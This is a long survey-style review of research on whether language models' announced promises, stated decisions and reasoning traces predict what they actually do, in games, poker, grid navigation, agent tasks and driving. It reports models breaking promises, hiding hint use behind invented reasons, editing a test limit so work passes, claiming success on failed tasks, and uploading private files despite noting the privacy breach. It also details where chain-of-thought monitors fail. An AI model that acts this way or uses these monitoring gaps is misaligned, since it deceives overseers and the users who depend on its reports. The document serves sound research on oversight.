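The same group had already studied these six games in a simpler form. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a single round and assigned the promises themselves. For example, they might tell a model that it had publicly announced a catch of two fish, list the other players' announcements, and then ask for its actual move with brief reasoning. They tested every distinct combination of announcements in groups of three to five, which gave each of nine models the same opportunities to break a promise. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios,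 with rates ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

A player that ignored its promises would break even more of them. In a game with two moves, its choice would match half of the assigned promises by coincidence, so it would break 50%. With six moves, it would break five out of six, or 83%. Three of the games have two moves and three have six, so it would break 67% on average. GPT-5-mini matched these rates exactly, breaking 50% of its promises in every two-move game and 83% in every six-move game, so its promises apparently made no difference to what it did.

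Qwen3-30B, by contrast, kept every promise about how much to contribute to a shared fund. The assigned promises varied between scenarios, so anyone who read them could have predicted its contributions perfectly. This is very different from Claude's perfect record in Weakest Link, where Claude made the same move every time.

Breaking a promise was also sometimes better for everyone. In another of the games, three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total, leaving everyone with nothing. In one scenario, the other two had announced four fish each, and the model had been assigned a promise of two. Keeping that promise would have made the lake collapse, whereas catching one fish would have saved it. The researchers still count catching one fish as a broken promise, but they classify it as "win-win", meaning that it helps the model without harming the group.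 The models took win-win deviations 73% of the time when available, and took deviations that helped them at the group's expense 38% of the time.

A second model, GPT-5.1, rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. In about 54% of cases, the reasoning either didn't mention the promise or mentioned it without acknowledging that the model was breaking it. This share ranged from 21% for Qwen3-235B to 89% for GPT-5-nano, and was above half for only four of the nine models.

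Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that models pursue payoffs without reflection, not that they deliberately deceive. Their evidence is limited. The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model could have considered a promise without mentioning it. The model also had less to acknowledge, because it hadn't chosen to make the promise. When the models in *When Agents Lie* chose their own announcements and wrote a plan first, the plans revealed most of the broken promises in advance. The two studies tested different models, but the contrast suggests that promise-breaking can look calculated or thoughtless depending on what the experimenters ask beforehand.

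Even a game's records can be ambiguous. In one logged case, Qwen3-30B concludes in its reasoning that catching 0 fish, as promised, is optimal, but the recorded move is 5. The researchers asked each question five times and treated the most common move as the model's decision, so the reasoning may come from a reply whose move wasn't the most common one.

### Poker: from reasoning to decision to action

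*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) separately measures whether a model's stated decision follows from its reasoning and whether the model carries out that decision. A failure at either step would look like a failure to act on its reasoning, but only a failure to carry out the decision would make the stated decision a poor predictor of the model's action.

Wang had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner each play 200 hands of Texas Hold'em. The same model filled all four seats at a table, with different instructions for each. Wang told the model in one seat to reason step by step, write a line in a fixed format, such as "DECISION: call", and then give the move itself as a command for the software.

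When Wang took the stated decision from this tagged line, it differed from the move in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.4% for DeepSeek and 1.8% for Gemini. Wang also tried a simple program that inferred the decision from phrases in the reasoning, such as "should raise". This gave apparent disagreement rates of 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini, but the program often picked the wrong move because poker reasoning tends to mention several. It also found no decision in about half of Haiku's replies. DeepSeek returns its reasoning in a separate field, so its answers contained almost nothing for the program to search.

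A researcher who relied on this program would have reported a say-do gap at least 12 times as large as the tagged one. Wang doesn't extend this criticism to all research on faithfulness, since many studies deliberately change the prompt or the trace instead of extracting decisions from prose. But a percentage based on free text should come with evidence that the researchers extracted the right decision.

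The tagged rates may also make the models look more consistent than they are. Only 62% of DeepSeek's replies contained a readable tag, because some ended too early. The tag and the move also appear in the same reply, with almost nothing between them, so the model has little opportunity to change course. Asking for a tag might itself make a model more consistent.

### A hand where the rule says raise

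To examine the step from reasoning to decision, Wang ran a separate test in which the models wrote four labelled lines before each move: equity, pot odds, a rule and a decision. Equity is roughly the hand's chance of winning. Pot odds measure the price of staying in:

pot odds = amount to call ÷ (pot + amount to call)

If staying in costs 10 chips and the pot holds 50, the pot odds are 10 ÷ 60, or about 0.167. A call makes money on average if the equity is higher than the pot odds. Wang's rule is to fold if the equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and call otherwise.

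In one logged hand, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The threshold for raising was 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217, so the rule it had just written out required a raise. Instead, Haiku wrote that it had decided to call because the hand was too marginal to raise against several opponents, and then it called.

Someone who applied the rule to Haiku's own numbers would have predicted a raise, but Haiku called, as it had stated in its decision line. The remark about a marginal hand may be the true reason for the call, in which case the calculation didn't affect the decision.

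Haiku played 150 hands in this test. Its move differed from a reference move calculated from simulated deals in 38% of the decisions with readable labels. Haiku had badly misjudged its equity in 38% of the 653 errors Wang could classify, and had misapplied the rule to reasonable estimates in 33%. The other 29% were borderline. DeepSeek misapplied the rule in only 8% of its errors, and more often misjudged its equity. The weakness in the step from reasoning to decision therefore varies considerably between models.

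All but one of Haiku's 218 misapplications were more cautious than the rule required. Wang suspected that hedging was responsible and told the model to apply the rule mechanically, without adding caveats about the hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and almost all of the remaining ones were still too cautious. Part of this asymmetry may come from the rule itself, because any departure from "raise" has to be towards caution.

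The rule was also hardly the model's own, since Wang's prompt supplied it in full and required the model to write it out. Wang acknowledges that the rule simplifies good play, and a sensible player might well prefer to call with a marginal hand against several opponents. Haiku could therefore have been right to override the rule, but the calculation would still have been a misleading guide to its move.

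Giving the model a rule without asking it to show its working also made little difference. Haiku agreed with the reference move 55% of the time when the prompt contained a similar rule and 53% when it contained only a general instruction to play well. Gemini did worst with the rule, at 49%. The instructions in a model's prompt therefore don't reliably predict what it will do, even when they tell it how to choose every move.

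### An earlier "knowing-doing gap"

Wang's results help to interpret an earlier finding. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported a "knowing-doing gap", in which models reasoned soundly about a hand and then acted differently. Another model scored 20 traces from each of five models for consistency between reasoning and action, on a scale from 0 to 2. The five averages ranged from 1.53 to 1.88. If every inconsistent trace had scored 0 and every other trace 2, between 6% and 24% of each model's traces would have been inconsistent.

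These rates are well above Wang's tagged ones, but the score covers every step from reasoning to action. A hand like Haiku's, in which the calculation favours a raise but the model decides to call, could lower the score even if the model then calls. The judge also had to interpret free text, although Dai and colleagues report that its scores agreed closely with human ones.

Neither point explains the paper's clearest example. Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that a three and a ten made a weak hand and that folding was best, and then it raised. Qwen2.5-3B is a very small model and had the lowest consistency scores of the five, so this kind of contradiction may have become rarer as models improved. The evidence for that trend is weak because there were only 20 traces per model.

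### Beliefs, values and moves on a map

A model can also choose a bad move because it has misread its situation. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* tries to distinguish this from a failure to use what the model has understood. The researchers tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a nine-by-nine map drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole map, wrote a reasoning trace and moved up, down, left or right. For comparison, the researchers also made it choose a move without reasoning.

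They calculated the belief-action gap in four steps:

1. They estimated the model's belief about its situation. To do this, they trained probes, small programs that read the model's activations, to identify where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The probes' output gives a probability for each possible situation.
2. They gave each situation a value, choosing the values that best explained the moves the model actually made.
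3. For each of the four moves, they averaged the value of the resulting situation over the probabilities from step 1.
4. They subtracted the average for the model's chosen move from the highest average.

For example, suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent is in one cell and a 20% chance that it is in another. Moving up leads to a value of 2.0 from the more likely cell and 0.5 from the other, so its expected value is 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7. Moving left leads to values of 1.0 and 1.5 respectively, so its expected value is 1.1. If no other move beats 1.7, the gap is 0.6 when the model moves left and zero when it moves up.

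Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 without reasoning to 0.268 after reasoning, meaning the model's moves became more consistent with its estimated beliefs and values. The change wasn't due to the probes decoding the map more accurately. In situations they hadn't been trained on, they identified the agent's exact position 35% of the time before reasoning and only 13% afterwards.

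The size of the fall is uncertain. The researchers fitted separate values for moves made with and without reasoning, so a gap of 0.1 may not mean the same thing in both cases. The fitted values also predicted only 29% of new moves made without reasoning and 45% of those made with it, while random guessing among four moves would predict 25%. When the fitted values explain the moves badly, the gap can be large even if the model acts consistently on values that the researchers failed to recover.

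The probes have limits too. In 15 situations, the researchers asked the model directly whether neighbouring cells were walls. It was right every time, while the probes were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction and on whether the model had reasoned. The model could evidently work out things the probes missed, although it might not have used them when it chose its move. A probe can also find information in the activations that doesn't influence the move.

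The calculation of the belief-action gap uses nothing that the model says, so the gap is not a say-do gap. But the researchers also questioned the model about the map at various points in its reasoning, and its answers were a weak guide to its moves. In three cases where it walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Of the 682 changes in its preferred move, only 14 coincided with an answer about the current map switching between right and wrong. Still, adding the answers to a forecast of when the model would abandon a good move raised the forecast's average precision from 0.27 to 0.33.

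### Transplanted reasoning

The same researchers tested whether the model's move depends on its reasoning trace or only on the map. They took the map from one decision and added the beginning of a reasoning trace from another, in which the model had chosen a different move. Then they made the model answer immediately and recorded the probability of each move. They used 396 such pairs and cut the borrowed trace after about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length.

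At all three points, the model gave the move that matched the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had originally made on that map. The borrowed reasoning influenced the model's choice more than the map did, even though the map was still in the prompt.

A tenth of a borrowed trace was enough, probably because it gave the model a false account of where it was. The early part of a trace mostly describes the map, and a model that reads that the key is directly above it might move up without checking the map again.

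The researchers could also change the model's move by inserting a single sentence claiming that its second choice was correct. When the model gave a probability below 0.7 to the move it would otherwise have made, it switched to the suggested move every time. When that probability was at least 0.95, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

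Editing the activations directly had much less effect. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as a random push of equal size. Replacing the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision switched the model to that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

Changing the words in the trace changed the moves, which is evidence that the trace affects the move. The experiments don't show that an ordinary trace contains everything that influenced the move. The model also had to answer immediately after the altered text, so it had no chance to correct a mistake. The results come from one fairly small model on one map. A driving model, which outputs a path rather than a word, may depend less on what it has written.

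### How early a forecast is possible

The researchers could also see when the model settled on a move, because they made it answer at up to 80 points in the trace for each of 1,276 decisions. Its preferred move changed six times on average and typically stopped changing about halfway through the trace (median 49%). The average probability of the move it eventually chose rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter.

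In 753 of these decisions, the researchers could identify a sentence where the model committed in writing to its eventual move. The model's preference had nearly always settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens in traces typically about 1,500 tokens long. A monitor that interrupts the model and asks for its move could therefore get a useful forecast well before the model commits to a move in writing.

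This doesn't show that the model had secretly decided and then pretended to deliberate for 500 tokens. Under the researchers' definition, a sentence counts as a commitment only if no later sentence mentions a different move, so a model that double-checks the alternatives will appear to commit late. In 63% of decisions, the text had already mentioned a candidate move by the time the preference settled. The settling point can also be identified only in hindsight, because even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preferred move still had a 9% chance of changing at least once.

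The tagged decisions in poker predict the next action almost perfectly, but they come so late that only software could block the action. In the promise games, the private plan predicted better than the announcement despite coming earlier, which suggests that the audience matters as well as the timing. A player makes an announcement partly to influence the others and may gain by misleading them, which it can't do through a plan they don't see. A supervisor would usually do better to read the plan, except where other players' choices are likely to change the best move, as in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

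Shi and colleagues did not vary who could read the plans, so we don't know whether they would stay as candid if the models were told that supervisors acted on the plans.

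## Reading the reasoning trace in question answering and in agent work

A reasoning trace resembles the private plans in the promise games, because the model writes it mainly for its own use. But supervisors usually read traces to learn whether an agent is cheating or whether something improper influenced its decision, as well as what it will do next. Researchers have studied this most closely in question answering, where the model's only action is to choose an answer.

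### The hint test

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention the hint. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models followed biases in a prompt without mentioning them, as Barez and colleagues recount.

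Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of its traces on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For hints that included the answer and a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's only 19%.

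Traces that didn't mention the hint were longer on average, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. Anthropic also trained Claude on hard maths and coding problems, expecting that a model that relied more on its trace would mention hints more often. The rate of mentions rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Another experiment rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this over 99% of the time, but in most scenarios they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of traces. They often invented reasons why the wrong answer was right.

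A trace can give a false reason and still let a reader predict correctly what the model will do, as with the deletion of "renders". A model that has seen a hint for C typically argues for C and then chooses it, so the hint test is evidence about whether traces give true reasons but not about whether they predict answers.

### Hints that take some working out

Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their questions weren't hard enough to force the models to use their traces. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, designed its experiment to address this limitation. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B maths problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers that would be hard to guess, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue.

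The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to small puzzles. One was a record of a change to a program, which gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR also checked whether each model could decode each clue without writing anything first. All three models could do this for the clues METR copied from Anthropic's tests.

In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could decode only in writing, METR found three in which a model may have left out both its working and its use of the clue. METR's standard for faithfulness is more lenient than Anthropic's. In one METR illustration, a model claims that it dreamt about multiplying 8 by 2, and later adds 7, as the clue requires. METR counts this trace as faithful because it shows the working, even though the model gives a false source for it. When METR counted only traces that acknowledged the clue as faithful, the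 models weren't reliably faithful even with complex clues.

METR then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, trace and answer, but not the clue, and asked it to judge whether the first model had solved the problem honestly. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the honest ones. It caught about 99% even when the first model could use the clue without any working, probably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a valid derivation.

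The experiment may make detection look easier than it is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the clues over 85% of the time, so METR wrote an unnatural prompt to make the models use them. METR acknowledges that this prompt could have made the models mention the clues more often. The honest runs also came from easier problems, which the model had solved at least once in ten attempts, so o3 may have been judging partly how hard each problem was.

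Dhoot (2026), in *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, repeated a similar experiment by Emmons and colleagues with 11 models from six families. A simple hint gave the answer directly, while a complex one might give it as the letter (X + D) mod 4, where A = 0, B = 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, and dividing their sum by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to C.

With simple hints, every model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than it chose that answer when given no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest difference was 5 points. Dhoot points out that models might have ignored the complex hints because they couldn't decode them, or because reasoning made them less likely to follow a hint. But when they did follow a complex hint, they usually wrote out the calculation.

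Whether a model needs its trace also depends on the model. Most of the 11 models had to write out a multiplication of two large numbers to decode a hint, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't. A task that forces one model to show its working may therefore reveal nothing about a better one. Yet models often show working that they could have skipped. In a test with five families of hints at three levels of difficulty, every model mentioned the hints it followed at least 70% of the time, even when it could decode them silently. The necessity argument can't explain this openness, which may come from training.

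### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A transformer performs many computations in parallel, so any readable account of them has to leave something out. They tested three small models without special training in reasoning. For each question, they generated 128 traces and calculated the probability that at least one of k traces would mention the hint:

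1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here n is the number of traces that led to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. With the professor's hint and 16 traces, this probability came close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. Generating more traces made little difference when the hint was in metadata or was a black square marking the answer.

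The probability that at least one trace mentions the hint rises as more traces are sampled, which Zaman and Srivastava interpret as a sign of incompleteness. But it would rise for any model that occasionally mentions the hint. If each trace has an independent 10% chance of mentioning it, at least one of 16 will do so 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). A supervisor who has only one trace still has a 90% chance of seeing no mention of the hint.

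Their stronger evidence comes from taking traces that the models wrote after seeing a hint, but that didn't mention it, and combining them with the original questions without the hint. Traces written after the professor's hint still made the hinted answer more likely. The hint had influenced the trace and the trace had influenced the answer, so the trace was more than a justification added afterwards. When the hint was metadata that stated the answer outright, most of its influence generally bypassed the trace.

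Barez and colleagues set a higher standard because people use traces to find out what went wrong. In their example, a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but misclassifies them as a static sign, and the trace reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trust the trace would look for the wrong fault. Barez and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on reasoning traces treated them as a way to interpret models, including 17 of the 27 on autonomous systems.

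Both sides accept that an incomplete trace can be informative. But if a hint changed the answer and the trace omits the hint, someone investigating the change lacks the fact they most need, whether the trace is called incomplete or unfaithful. METR's results suggest that the omission may matter much less to someone who only wants to detect cheating.

### Measuring what a monitor gains

OpenAI's researchers focus on detection. A model doing a long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that also knows this can still follow the calculation. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI released in December 2025 and the machine-learning conference ICML published in 2026, measure how well a monitor can identify particular features of a model's behaviour. They use 13 evaluations of three types:

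- **Intervention:** these extend the hint test. The researchers change the prompt, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the model.
- **Process:** these use problems with only a few known solutions. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, given its lifetime and the distance it travels. All the listed solutions use relativity, so if the model answers correctly, the monitor looks for one of them.
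- **Outcome-property:** these test for behaviour that the researchers can verify without the trace. If a model passes the tests for an impossible programming task, for example, it must have cheated.

They score the monitor by multiplying two rates, and call the result g-mean²:

share of positive cases it flags × share of negative cases it clears

Suppose an agent cheats in 20 of 100 runs. A monitor that flags 16 of those and clears 72 of the other 80 is right on 0.8 of the cheating runs and 0.9 of the rest, so it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flagged a random half of the runs would score about 0.25. One that never flagged anything would be right in 80 runs but score zero.

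This score doesn't depend on how often the agent cheats, which makes it easier to compare models that cheat at different rates. But a supervisor also needs to know the rate. If the agent cheated in only 1% of runs, the same monitor would raise about 12 false alarms for every real one.

Intervention tests need an adjustment because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose a model chooses the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. At least 60 of every 85 hinted answers, or 71%, must be due to the hint. A monitor gets the maximum detection score if it flags at least that share. But in Guan and colleagues' example, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so the hint causes 80 of every 85 hinted answers. A monitor could miss a quarter of those 80 and still get the maximum score.

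GPT-5 Thinking usually served as the monitor. It received only the trace, only the actions (tool calls, their results and the final answer), or everything. It did much better with only the trace than with only the actions, and generally best with everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was relatively easy to monitor from its actions, which was unusual, but its traces were the least informative of any model tested. Guan and colleagues caution that all their monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at reading traces from other OpenAI models.

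The monitor could also learn more by asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done something "sketchy". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new reasoning trace behind it.

### The tests with tools

Six of the 13 evaluations use tools. One tests whether a user's stored personal details bias the model's recommendations. The others cover sabotage of OpenAI's code, malicious side-tasks, other kinds of scheming, impossible programming tasks, and tasks where the tools fail or essential information is missing.

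In the evaluations without tools, the trace was also much more useful than the actions, so its value doesn't depend on the model being able to act. It is harder to tell whether tools make the trace more useful. All five outcome-property evaluations use tools, but only one of the other eight does, so any difference between evaluations with and without tools could come from the type of test.

In four of the five outcome-property evaluations, the monitor caught most of the misbehaviour. The misses that Guan and colleagues examined seemed to be labelling errors. False alarms were a bigger problem, partly because monitors often flagged agents that had tried a malicious task and failed, which the original scoring didn't count as misbehaviour. The researchers filtered out some of these cases.

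The exception was the evaluation with failing tools. In one version, a model must answer a question about a chart, but the image is missing. Some models claimed to have completed such tasks, and their traces contained no sign that they were lying. Guan and colleagues suggest that this behaviour is simple enough to need no written reasoning. OpenAI also reports very low scores on Scruples, an evaluation without tools that tests whether a model's judgement of a personal dispute shifts towards the user's side.

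### Noise and possible "impossible" tasks

The original intervention scores were sensitive to noise. The researchers ran each question 30 times with the change to the prompt and 30 times without it. Even if the change had no effect, it would appear to work on about half the questions by chance. The researchers kept those questions, so they penalised the monitor for not finding an influence that didn't exist.

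In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced a correction that uses 18 of the 30 runs in each condition to decide whether the effect is large enough to count, and the other 12 to score the monitor. Using the same runs for both would favour questions where luck had exaggerated the effect. On a test of whether models deliberately underperform, monitorability had appeared to drop late in one model's training. The correction showed that, by then, too few questions had a real effect to give a reliable score.

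The stricter filter can leave little data. When other researchers applied it to three small DeepSeek models later in 2026, only 3% to 5% of questions qualified on one maths test, and 16% to 24% on two other tests. The qualifying questions also differed between models, so the models' scores weren't directly comparable.

The same researchers rebuilt the programming tasks that were meant to be impossible and found that some could be solved. One task set a limit of 96 characters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid solution in 93. In another case, the model treated a limit of 20 characters as a mistake and changed the test to allow 2,000. This is arguably cheating, but the model explained its reason. When the researchers counted only unjustified workarounds as cheating, the monitor's scores on the tasks with length limits rose by about 17 percentage points. A low score on these tasks can therefore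 result from disagreement about what counts as cheating, as well as from uninformative traces.

### Altering the reasoning and the decision

A monitor's success doesn't show whether the trace affected what the model did. To test this, Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, reversed the logic of the first step in reasoning traces from a GPT-4o-based model and let the model continue from there. Khanzadeh calls the model an agent, but it only answered questions. Its final answer stayed essentially the same in 96% of cases on science and 92% on general knowledge, but only 20% on maths. In one case, the model reached its original conclusion even after being made to start from the premise that humans aren't causing climate change.

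Khanzadeh describes much of this reasoning as "theater". But in later steps the model often corrected the contradiction. If it wrote down the correction, the rest of the trace may have explained the answer well. In the map experiment described above, by contrast, the model had to move immediately after reading the borrowed reasoning, and it usually followed that reasoning.

The figures are also uncertain. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions but bases the overall rate of 77% on 30 traces. That is too few to give the percentages for separate subjects, because 96% and 92% would require at least 23 and 12 traces, or 35 in total. The large difference between maths and factual questions is plausible, since a model can recall a fact but often has to work out a sum.

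In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on a choice about acting, whether to call a tool, using two sets of requests. A probe of each model's activations predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.9 before the model had written any reasoning. That alone doesn't show the trace was irrelevant, because the request and the list of tools often make the right choice obvious.

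The researchers then pushed the activations towards or away from calling a tool. At the strongest settings, this changed the decision in up to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test. Pushing in an unrelated direction changed no decisions. In one case, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool adjusted the volume. Without the push, the model explained that it couldn't play the song. With the push, it reasoned that the user might want the volume set to 100, and called the tool.

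Someone who read that trace would correctly predict the tool call but be wrong about the reason for it, as in the hint test. However, the researchers kept pushing the activations while the model wrote its reasoning, so it is not surprising that the reasoning fitted the new decision. In an ordinary trace, the model might do more to correct an early inclination. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) also identifies an internal signal for this choice. It suggests that an agent's standing instructions incline it to call a tool, and that the content of a request can suppress this inclination.

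### Actions that contribute nothing

Tool calls can also mislead an observer about an agent's reasons. *FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies models that crop or enlarge parts of a picture before answering a question about it. It cites Hou and colleagues, who found that only about half of the runs with correct answers include a crop of the relevant part. It also cites research in which models did nearly as well without seeing the crops.

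FaithEyes attributes the problem to training that gives a bonus for any tool call followed by a correct answer, and to feedback that doesn't tell the model whether a crop was useful. To test the effect of the feedback, the researchers had a larger model judge each crop and added its verdict to the tool's output, without retraining the models. One model, Thyme, improved on all six benchmarks, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. Another, DeepEyes, improved on four and got worse on two. The FaithEyes method trains a model to judge its own crops and scales the bonus by the share of crops that help.

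When an agent zooms in on a road sign, the action log shows only that it had the information, though a monitor will naturally assume that it used the sign to answer. Lin and colleagues make a similar distinction in their study of refunds and other workplace tasks, where they could observe what evidence an agent had gathered but not whether the agent relied on it.

### Announcing a new strategy and repeating the old one

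Agents that operate a computer through its screen leave long traces and a detailed record of what they do. *CURA* analyses one such agent on 361 desktop tasks. The agent solved 290 and failed 71, but claimed success in 64 of the failures. Its claims of success were true 80.7% of the time, barely above its overall success rate of 80.3%, so they were almost useless for predicting whether it had solved a task. A weaker agent's claims were more informative. It solved 32% of the tasks overall, but 45% of those it claimed to have solved.

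The agent was often more candid in its traces than in its final reports. In one trace, it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" and then reported that it had finished. Its instructions may explain some of these cases, because a separate stage checked whether each task was possible and the agent was told not to second-guess the result. In four of the seven impossible tasks that passed this check, the agent correctly wrote in its trace that the task was impossible but deferred to the earlier verdict.

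The researchers searched the traces for 16 expressions such as "different approach" and "not working". At least one appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. They counted a say-do gap when the agent used one of these expressions and then repeated a recent action. The table shows each signal's AUC for separating failed runs from successful ones, where chance is 0.5.

| Signal | AUC |
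|---|---|
| Say-do gaps | 0.69 |
| Expressions of difficulty or a change of strategy | 0.76 |
| Total amount of text written | 0.80 |
| Amount of text and number of steps | 0.79 |
| The same, plus the expressions, say-do gaps and use of the Escape key | 0.80 |

Say-do gaps indicated trouble, but they were less informative than the amount of text the agent wrote. Adding them and the other behavioural signals to the measures of length made no detectable difference. Failed runs were 2.4 times as long as successful ones, so a struggling agent had more time to announce strategies it didn't follow. The traces may still have contained other useful information, because counting expressions is a crude way to read them.

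The researchers also built an alarm that combined the expressions with measures such as unusual changes on the screen. It caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and went off in 7% of successful runs. It missed all five failures in the word processor and media player. In one document-editing task, the agent correctly carried out a plan based on wrong assumptions about what the user wanted. Its words and actions agreed, so checking their consistency couldn't have revealed the problem.

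Other agents have shown similar contradictions. *CANDID* (2026) reports that computer-use agents frequently repeat the same behaviour even after feedback designed to break the loop. In a more serious case from *Just Do It!?* (2025), an agent based on GPT-4.1 correctly reasoned that uploading sensitive files to a public shared folder would violate privacy, then started the upload. A monitor reading the trace would have detected that the agent recognised the danger, but might have wrongly predicted that it would stop.

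### Acting or difficulty?

Most of this evidence suggests that what a reasoning trace reveals depends on the task's difficulty, as the necessity argument predicts. Dhoot's models, which had no tools, were much more likely to follow a hint without mentioning it when the hint was simple than when it required calculation. When agents had tools, monitors caught most sabotage, which requires planning, but missed some false claims that a task was complete, which an agent can make in a single sentence.

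Length helps too, but only if the extra text contains the relevant reasoning. Guan and colleagues generally found that the same model was easier to monitor when they set it to reason for longer. During the training of two OpenAI models, monitorability also largely rose and fell with the length of the traces. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a large model's ability and be easier to monitor, though it used more computation. In Anthropic's hint tests, however, the traces that concealed the hint were longer than those that revealed it. A model can fill a long trace with arguments for an answer that it got from somewhere else.

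Acting does give a monitor something to compare with the trace. If an agent writes that it will try another approach and then clicks the same button, the monitor can see a contradiction that wouldn't be visible in a single answer. This may partly explain why monitors did best when they saw both the trace and the actions. But these studies didn't compare how much a model's trace helped the monitor when the model worked on the same problem with and without tools. Acting could still make traces somewhat more or less informative than the difficulty of the task alone would predict.

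## Robots and self-driving vehicles

When an agent calls a tool, its statement and its command are both text. A model controlling a robot outputs its movements as numbers, and a sentence such as "pick up the soup" fits many different arm movements. The robot's cameras may also give the model most of the information it needs to choose a movement before it writes anything. A robot's actions can therefore differ from its stated intention because the model acted on the images instead of the words, or because it tried to follow the words and executed the movement badly.

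### Where a robot's reasoning comes from

*Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format called embodied chain-of-thought. At each step, the model restates the task, writes a plan, picks the current subtask, names the next movement and lists the objects it can see before it outputs an action. Driving models write something similar. In Foutter and colleagues' version, the model describes the scene and gives its justification, then writes one label for speed, such as yielding, and one for steering, such as keeping its lane. It then outputs 24 points for the car to pass through over the next six seconds.

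Recordings of people driving cars or operating robot arms contain movements but no reasons, so researchers usually have another model add the reasons. Foutter and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave it the camera image, the path the driver took and a chart of the car's speed, but did not allow it to mention the path or the chart in its description or justification. The driving model then learned to imitate both this text and the path.

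The justification is one model's guess, made with hindsight, about why a driver did something. A driving model that imitates such guesses perfectly will write plausible reasons for good driving, but those may not be the reasons for its own path.

The text also changes much more slowly than the movement. In 1,110 recorded episodes of robot arms at work, Duan and colleagues found that on average 91.6% of the plan stayed the same from one step to the next. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that language is better suited to whole tasks than to controlling movement. A sentence about a subtask has to cover many movements, so it gives little guidance about the next one. Even if the arm does pick up the soup, an observer could not have known from the sentence whether it would sweep past a glass on the way.

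### Better paths without better reasons

Alpamayo is a family of NVIDIA driving models that write reasoning before they output a path. Foutter and colleagues compared a version trained only to imitate annotated examples with one trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. For 200 driving scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning differed and whether each version's reasoning fit the scene. The researchers also recorded which version's path was closer, on average, to the one the human driver took.

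The further training improved steering most reliably where it also improved the reasoning. But the car's path often became more accurate where both versions' reasoning matched the scene equally poorly, and even where the annotator preferred the earlier version's reasoning. Where the two versions' reasoning was of similar quality, speed control improved about as much when the reasoning didn't match the scene as when it did.

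Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, which seems right, partly because their categories divide 200 scenes into small groups. A path can also improve while the written reasoning still guides it, for example if both versions write "turn right" but the later one takes the corner more smoothly. This doesn't as easily explain the cases where the reasoning got worse and the path got better. Either way, a supervisor can't take better driving as a sign of better reasoning.

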